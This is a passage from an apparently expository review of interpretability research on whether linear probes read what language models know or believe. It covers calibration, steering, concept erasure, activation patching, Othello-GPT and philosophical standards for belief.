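The probe and the model's answers often confidently contradicted each other only on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's lead to better calibration, meaning its probabilities more closely match how often it is right. Combining the two improved results on science questions, which suggests that the model's answers also contained information the probe had missed.

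The comparison favoured the probe, because it had learned from labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9% on science questions and 4.0% on true-or-false claims. The probe stayed ahead only on the web-search questions, by 1.7%. The researchers also suspected that a better prompt would change the results, especially for the true-or-false claims. The original model's accuracy on those claims was 50.4%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer.

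### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B lists of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were invalid because of a single change in meaning, such as an added negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

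A probe trained on the model's activations for 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data, and tested on the last, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The margin between the model's YES and NO logits, which needs no training, also separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered YES because this margin was above zero for every conclusion.

For example, suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 4 and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 1. The model answers YES to all four, although both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones. If the model needed a margin above 3.5 to answer YES, all four answers would be right.

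Villuri and colleagues made the same correction by fitting a single threshold, again without using the structure they tested it on. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893).

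The next table compares three sizes of Qwen3.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy if the model can only choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

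The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The margin can't show this failure because it compares YES with NO without measuring how much probability the model gives to either.

The probe's advantage was barely distinguishable from zero in the largest model, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.0189. The probe could still help with individual errors, since it correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly.

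Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC varied far less. Much of the apparent prompt sensitivity may therefore be a shifting threshold. All the tasks were synthetic, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

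### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three possibilities.

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
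| Absent | Low | About as low | Nothing that relies on a linear reading |

Only the concealed regime fits the idea that a model knows something it doesn't express. The always-YES model was mostly miscalibrated, and a small concealed part accounts for the remaining 0.076.

A margin with an AUROC far below 0.5 fits none of the three. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them, and changing the threshold could not correct that.

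To test whether the method also detects when information is absent, they asked the 0.6B model whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves on a grid. Every false position was the correct answer for another path, so the position alone gave no clue, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. The model again always answered YES. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to detect. For two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's advantage on these shorter paths was larger than on the logic task, although neither reading was strong.

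The logic task needed text-only baselines because an invalid conclusion may simply sound odd. A word-overlap score between premises and conclusion had an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder reached 0.642, both well below the probe. But a probe on the model's activations reached 0.817 even when the prompt left out the premises, so much of the signal came from the conclusion itself. The clearest evidence that the model was checking the logic is that, on conclusions that swapped who did what but kept the same words, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

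When models wrote their own conclusions, comparing the probe with a text-only baseline removed the apparent gap. In the 4B model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a correctness probe was at most about 3 points more accurate than the best baseline using only features of the prompt, a difference within the noise.

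### How strong is the output measure?

A bad threshold can't explain every gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score would change nothing. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a way of scoring answers, as

K = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

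K is the share of pairs, each made of a correct and a wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations has a higher average K than every score based on its output. One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose number is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct, ranked five correctly, and a probe ranked all eight.

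Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best output measure. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one even though the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is better evidence for hidden knowledge than a comparison with written answers, but it isn't conclusive. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output measure, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. They also trained the probe on other questions about the same four relations (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), so it may have learned what correct answers to such questions tend to look like. The practical benefit was modest. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 generated answers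 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%.

A probe's large lead over the model's output can also depend on how the output is measured. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed difference-of-means directions from 50 questions each and used them to choose among candidate answers. The directions beat the model's output by up to 32 percentage points on school science and exam questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But they measured the output by the probability the model gives to the words of each answer, which can be low for a correct answer just because its wording is unusual. P(True) always did better than such probabilities in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, so a stronger output measure might have narrowed the gap.

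### Why TruthfulQA is different

*The Confidence Manifold* compared four datasets in Qwen2 7B and also found the largest gap on TruthfulQA, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 and a classifier based on distances to the average activations of correct and incorrect answers had 0.93. On the other three datasets, the two methods performed about the same, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True) and 0.91 to 0.97 for the classifier.

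The paper attributes this to TruthfulQA's focus on popular misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. When a model does so, any measure based on its output will reflect the misconception, while a classifier trained on factual labels can learn to label it false. But this explanation makes it doubtful that the classifier reads a belief, because if the model really holds the misconception, a good belief probe should agree with the output.

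The classifier might instead use signs of a misconception in the answer's wording. *The Confidence Manifold* rules out answer length, which had an AUROC of only 0.54 on its own, but true answers could differ from popular misconceptions in other ways. Training a classifier on the answers without their questions would show how well wording alone separates the two.

Results from a test across 15 models are more favorable to the probes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) selected the half of the claims on which each model was most confident, meaning those where its probability of YES was furthest from 0.5. They then subtracted the AUROC of the model's output from that of a probe. The table gives the median difference for two kinds of probe.

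| Claims | Wrong among confident answers | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Whether one text implies another | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Marks and Tegmark's simple statements | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

On TruthfulQA, both probes beat the output in every model. The advantage was small in the largest model, Llama 405B (+0.03 and +0.06), but large in Gemma 4 31B (+0.36 and +0.44), so it doesn't depend only on model size. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful where models are often confident and wrong.

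But selecting confident answers can favour the probe. Many of the models leaned towards YES. If a model answers YES to everything, its confident half consists of the claims with the highest margins, and because these margins vary less, they are less useful for ranking the claims. For example, if the margins for true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal spread and have an overall AUROC of 0.89, the AUROC among the higher half is only about 0.77. A probe with the same overall AUROC, but with errors unrelated to the output's, would stay at 0.89 and seem to lead by 0.12. This lead would show that the probe has some information the output lacks, but not that it is more accurate overall.

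### Better calibrated than stated confidence

Probes do better when the question is how likely an answer is to be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, and another 100 with 50% confidence and gets 50 right, its error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

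In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions to read the activation between a model's written reasoning and its answer. Across two reasoning models and four datasets, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence. These are the results for Qwen3 14B.

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error of the probe |
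|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A probe can be well calibrated without much information. One that gave every answer a 73% chance of being right would be almost perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA. But its calibration error on EntityQuestions would be about 0.46, so the actual probe must have detected that the model was less likely to answer those questions correctly.

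The probe was much worse at identifying which of several answers to the same question was right. Its AUROC was about 0.65 in one model and 0.64 in the other, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model knows the answer to. Gekhman and colleagues found a larger advantage for their probe on such comparisons, possibly because they trained it on right and wrong answers to the same question.

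Part of the advantage in calibration also comes from the labels used to fit the probe. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The two ranked forecasts almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758), but the stated probabilities were on a distorted scale. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

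*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) rescaled several confidence measures by fitting a logistic curve. The best measure based on the model's output then had a Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) of 0.187, compared with 0.184 for a linear probe. Xi and colleagues argue that such rescaling seldom carries over to new data, which may be where a probe is most useful.

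### Readings taken before the answer

During step-by-step reasoning, a probe can make a prediction before the model states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words so far. A fine-tuned language model reading the same text was a stronger baseline, and across questions the probe did not outperform it.

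Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, replaced an earlier step in an arithmetic problem with a wrong one. Probes detected the change with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings, while measures of the model's uncertainty about its next words reached at most 0.70. But the same probes hardly predicted whether the final answer would be wrong. None of the uncertainty measures came from asking the model whether the earlier step was right, so the model might have been able to report the error.

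An answer that a probe finds during reasoning may not be the model's final answer. When a model weighs several candidates, it names them one after another, and its activations just before each name must contain the information needed to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer. Both probes read the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle, when it had not yet named the right one. The model went on to solve every puzzle in the analysis.

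| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5, a probe could read the final answer only shortly before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who looked only at the one-token result could mistake a signal about the next word for a decision.

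The final-answer probe could detect a weak signal. When Han and colleagues added a vector for the right answer to the activations at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy rose to 31.7%. They acknowledge that the model could encode its answer in a form the probe would miss.

The opposite pattern appeared when Qwen3 8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions. A probe with access to all activations up to the current token beat a baseline that always chose the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points when predicting the final answer, and by 23.0 points when predicting the next option the model mentioned. The advantage for the final answer was already 40.2 points before the model had referred to any option. The probe tracked the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. On questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer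 11.5% of the time.

The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and read from different positions. Han and colleagues tried to run both tasks with the same models and probe design, but the next-mention probes didn't train reliably on the puzzles, so it is still unclear which difference reversed the result.

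## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model sometimes uses the information that a probe reads. When researchers edit the board position that a probe reads from a model trained on the game Othello, the model's predicted moves change to fit the edited board. A probe can also tell where phrases begin and end from the activations of BERT, an older language model, but erasing this information hardly affects BERT's word predictions. Researchers test whether a model uses such information by changing its activations while it runs, but every way of doing this can mislead.

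### Information the model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A second version held the subject's grammatical number constant, and a third held the object's constant. The table shows how accurately probes read each property from one type of network; guessing is 50% accurate.

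| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still above chance and about the same in both versions. In a simpler task, a network compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" elsewhere in half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

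These networks were small and weren't transformers. Large language models are even more likely to carry information that a given answer doesn't need, because they are trained to predict many kinds of text and a token's activations also help predict later tokens.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the model uses what a probe reads along v, its behaviour should change as it would if the concept itself had changed. A change of some other kind isn't enough. Yetman points out that someone could use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, which would have nothing to do with the streets it shows. Similarly, a large α can disrupt the model so much that it writes nonsense, and a smaller one may only make certain words more likely. Adding random directions of the same length shows how much of the effect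 comes from disturbance alone.

### Flipping a square in Othello

Othello lets researchers check whether the change fits the concept, because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

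Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves, without the board, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Small neural networks used as probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on an untrained model.

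To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted an activation until the probe read one square as a different colour. They repeated the edit at several layers, since later layers could otherwise use unedited information. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised sequences of moves.

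Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done badly because of how the squares were labelled. When they labelled squares "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% when the labels were "black" and "white".

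The labels matter so much because averaging over black and white discs can cancel the difference between "mine" and "yours". Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and suppose that the disc shifts the activation by mv, where v is a fixed vector. Black discs have m = 1 on black's turns and m = −1 on white's turns, and white discs have the reverse, so over a whole game the shifts for each color average out to about zero. The difference of means between black and white is therefore about zero, even though v separates "mine" from "yours" perfectly. Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction behaves the same way, except that negation flips the sign instead of the change of turn.

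The 75% score also looks less impressive given that about 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would get about 76% right.

Nanda and colleagues then flipped squares just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

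Probe results can therefore mislead when the researcher's categories differ from the model's. A linear probe may fail because of the mismatch, and a more complex probe may succeed because it converts the model's categories into the researcher's itself, here by combining "mine" with whose turn it is. A truth probe could have the same problem if the model tracks whether a claim fits the current speaker rather than whether it is true.

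Even in Othello-GPT, edits don't work best in the layers where probes are most accurate. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. Edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves, but edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes there were 99.5% accurate. The model has probably computed its moves by then. A one-layer version encoded the board linearly but didn't use that encoding, and still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

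The model can also reach an answer in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than it identified the complete board. Yet flipping squares still worked at that stage of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Erasing a concept

Erasure tests whether the model does worse without the information. One method, iterative nullspace projection, comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept, then removes that direction from every activation:

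x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

After one direction is removed, a new classifier can often still predict the concept, because several directions may each carry part of it. The method therefore removes the new classifier's direction too, and repeats the process until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

*LEACE* (2023) does the same job in one step. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under the usual convex losses, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Among all linear edits that achieve this, it chooses the one that changes the activations least. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

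x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference of means, μ the average of all activations and Σ their covariance. In the first section's example, two true statements had the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones had (1, 1) and (1, 3). After erasure, the true statements are at (2, 1) and (3, 3), and so are the false ones. The second number, which didn't differ on average between the groups, stays the same.

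If the model uses the concept, erasing it should hurt performance on tasks that need it, and hurt more than removing the same number of random directions. But erasure can also remove other features that are correlated with the concept. In the earlier example, the probe confused truth with commonness because the two were perfectly correlated in its training data. Erasing the probe's direction would remove both, so a drop in performance wouldn't show which one the model had been using.

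Erasure can also remove too little, because the rest of the model isn't linear. Two groups with the same average can still differ in spread, which a nonlinear step could detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If the positive examples score −1, −1 and 2 and the negative examples all score 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.33.

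### What BERT loses

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which was easy because each word was visible in the input.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
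|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six is too few to estimate a correlation well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. BERT may also use them slightly when filling in hidden words, the task it was trained on. On that task, erasing the start and end of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and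 0.4 for erasing random directions.

The large drops are less reliable than they look, because the method removed hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

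| Property erased | Iterative nullspace projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the older method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. With LEACE, erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by about 7 points instead of 85, but erasing any of the three properties still did more damage than removing random directions. Giving the erased labels back to the model restored most of its performance. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries, but the older method's tendency to remove too much doesn't undermine the original result there, since removing too much should have caused damage and none appeared.

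### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, A and B, and replaces an activation in the second run with the matching one from the first. If the model uses the concept at that layer and token, its output for B should move towards its output for A. Unlike steering, patching uses an activation that the model computed. But replacing the full activation also copies any other differences between the inputs that it encodes, so the inputs should differ only in the concept.

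Swapping along a single direction v, scaled to length 1, is more specific:

x′_B = x_B + [v·(x_A − x_B)] v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can succeed by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every statement, but changing it would affect later layers. The model gets its answer by another route, c, which is also 1 or −1. Its output is 2b + c.

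If v = (1, 1)/√2, swapping along v from a true statement, (1, 0), into a false one, (−1, 0), changes the false statement's activation to (0, 1). Its output changes from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for a true statement. Although a has no effect on the output and b never normally varies, this result makes it look as if the model stores the truth value it uses along v. Swapping a and b separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap would change the output.

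Makelov and colleagues also found cases of this in real language models, including one in factual recall. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitively correct explanations can meet it. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The risk seems greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. In the example, the difference of means between true and false statements is (2, 0), and swapping along it would correctly leave the output unchanged. A probe's direction isn't chosen for its effect on the output, so it is less likely to act through a dormant pathway. It can still do so by chance, so there is reason to test an effect on new inputs and to check whether the parts of the direction work separately.

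### Is the best detector also the best direction for steering?

Models often don't use what a probe reads. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests methods on both detection and steering, found that simple directions such as the difference of means were among the best at detecting concepts. For steering, writing an instruction in the prompt worked better than any method that edited activations.

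Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied why the two come apart, using 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with it. For a small step along v, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J describes how small changes in the activation affect the logits, and r is 1 for words associated with the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each word by its current probability.

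The first factor, capacity, measures how much the direction affects the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on the total probability q that the context gives to words associated with the concept. It equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.01 when q is 0.01%. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours those words. Steering worked well only when all three were high, and low alignment could make steering suppress the concept.

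Only a small share of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, had much capacity. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probes. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only 128 high-capacity directions. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. The ordinary probes had evidently relied partly on directions that help to predict the label but have little effect on the output. But the restricted probes often did no better than the difference of means, so this simpler method may already avoid much of the problem.

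The direction that would most promote a concept also depended on the context. When Shafran and Geva calculated this direction in one text and applied it in another, it kept at most 40% of its alignment. This may help explain why the effect of Lampinen and colleagues' steering could reverse during a conversation. It also means a fixed direction may fail to steer in a context where the model uses the concept.

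*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives another reason not to treat failed steering as proof that the model doesn't use a concept. In Llama 8B, steering along a direction for continents raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while directions for concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. Steering worked when the direction aligned with the model's output. It could fail for a concept that the model uses only in an intermediate step or encodes nonlinearly.

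These studies also don't establish whether models use what truth probes read. Whether a text mentions a continent is visible in its words, but a model can use its judgement of a claim without writing "true" or "false". Steering along truth directions has had mixed results.

### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

The tests so far start with the probe's direction and measure what happens afterwards. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead traced which earlier computations produce the probe's score. They replaced the model's feed-forward steps with an approximation built from many small features, only a few of which are active at once. They then mapped which features raised the probe's score and, separately, which raised the logit of the next token. They removed features that appeared in only one map and features that appeared in both. These are the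 results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truth score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's map | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's map | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both maps | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate mechanisms. For toxicity, the features specific to the probe seem to have little influence on the next token. The shared features matter more for truth: removing them almost eliminated the probe's score and changed two thirds of the tokens, so much of what the truth probe reads comes from computations that also affect the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features specific to the truth probe didn't change its score, so the method hadn't found what the probe depends on in that model.

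Some of the separation also comes from the design, because features that appear in only one map should mainly affect that map's target. And the next token in these prompts may not have depended on whether the statement was true. If so, a model that uses truth elsewhere would still produce the same token.

The maps are more informative about what the truth probe reads. One of the probe's most important features responds strongly to the names of cities and countries, and another to factual claims in the style of news reports. Palit and colleagues suggest that the first helps to detect geographical mismatches, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. But a feature that responds to place names in general can't identify a mismatch on its own, so part of the probe's score may reflect topic and style. Removing the same features while the model labels statements as TRUE or FALSE would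 show whether its judgements also depend on them.

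## When does a reading count as a belief?

Whether a reading counts as a belief depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers hold that a system's behaviour settles what it believes, regardless of its internal states. Others require a particular kind of internal state, for which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Probes on large models satisfy some of these conditions better than others. Even a state that satisfied all four might be only an assumption the model uses for the current task.

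### Beliefs with and without internal states

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that believing a claim means being disposed to act as if it were true. Decision theorists can derive an agent's degrees of belief from its preferences alone. On these accounts, a truth probe provides at most indirect evidence of belief. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, however, require an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right causal role in the system.

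*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies belief through behaviour, inferring a hidden variable from a model's responses to prompts that ask for different outputs or decisions about the same case. For the most capable models, one variable was enough to reconstruct the responses to 16 prompts with AUCs above 0.90. The variable is part of the researchers' statistical model, so this result doesn't show whether the network has a matching state.

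With people, researchers can also pay for honest reports. Suppose someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + 2px − x²

which is highest when x = p. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents for announcing 1.

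Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, whereas researchers can inspect and edit every activation. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag to work out what to write. Their objection about limited behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents.

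### Four conditions

All four conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein think that calling a state belief-like is more useful the better the state satisfies them.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on claims the model should have learned | Score the probe on simple, settled facts |
| Coherence | Readings fit together logically and don't depend on phrasing | Compare a claim with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other claims |
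| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works in every domain | Apply a frozen probe to a domain left out of training |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief | Change the state and see whether decisions that depend on the claim get worse |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. But reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. They require accuracy only where the model should have true beliefs, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with remarks about the rain rather than monetary policy. This restriction weakens the condition because settled facts also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so an accurate probe might detect either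 of these properties instead of truth.

Coherence tests check whether a probe's readings are consistent with each other, so they don't need true/false labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, then "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should get no more than 0.9. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

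But as Farquhar and colleagues showed, readings of something other than truth can be coherent too. Suppose a probe reads experts' average confidence. One expert gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.1, and another gives each 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Averaging coherent probabilities always produces coherent probabilities, so coherence alone can't distinguish a model's own confidence from its estimate of the experts' average.

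Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that a model that tracked truth differently in every domain had beliefs in some sense, but a probe couldn't reveal its beliefs on topics for which researchers have no labels. The standard for uniformity also depends on the available tools. A model may represent the truth of "A and B" at a later layer than the truth of A, and a method that predicted the right layer for each sentence could still be uniform. Uniformity isn't enough to show that a reading is a belief, because a probe that detects questions might also work equally well in every domain.

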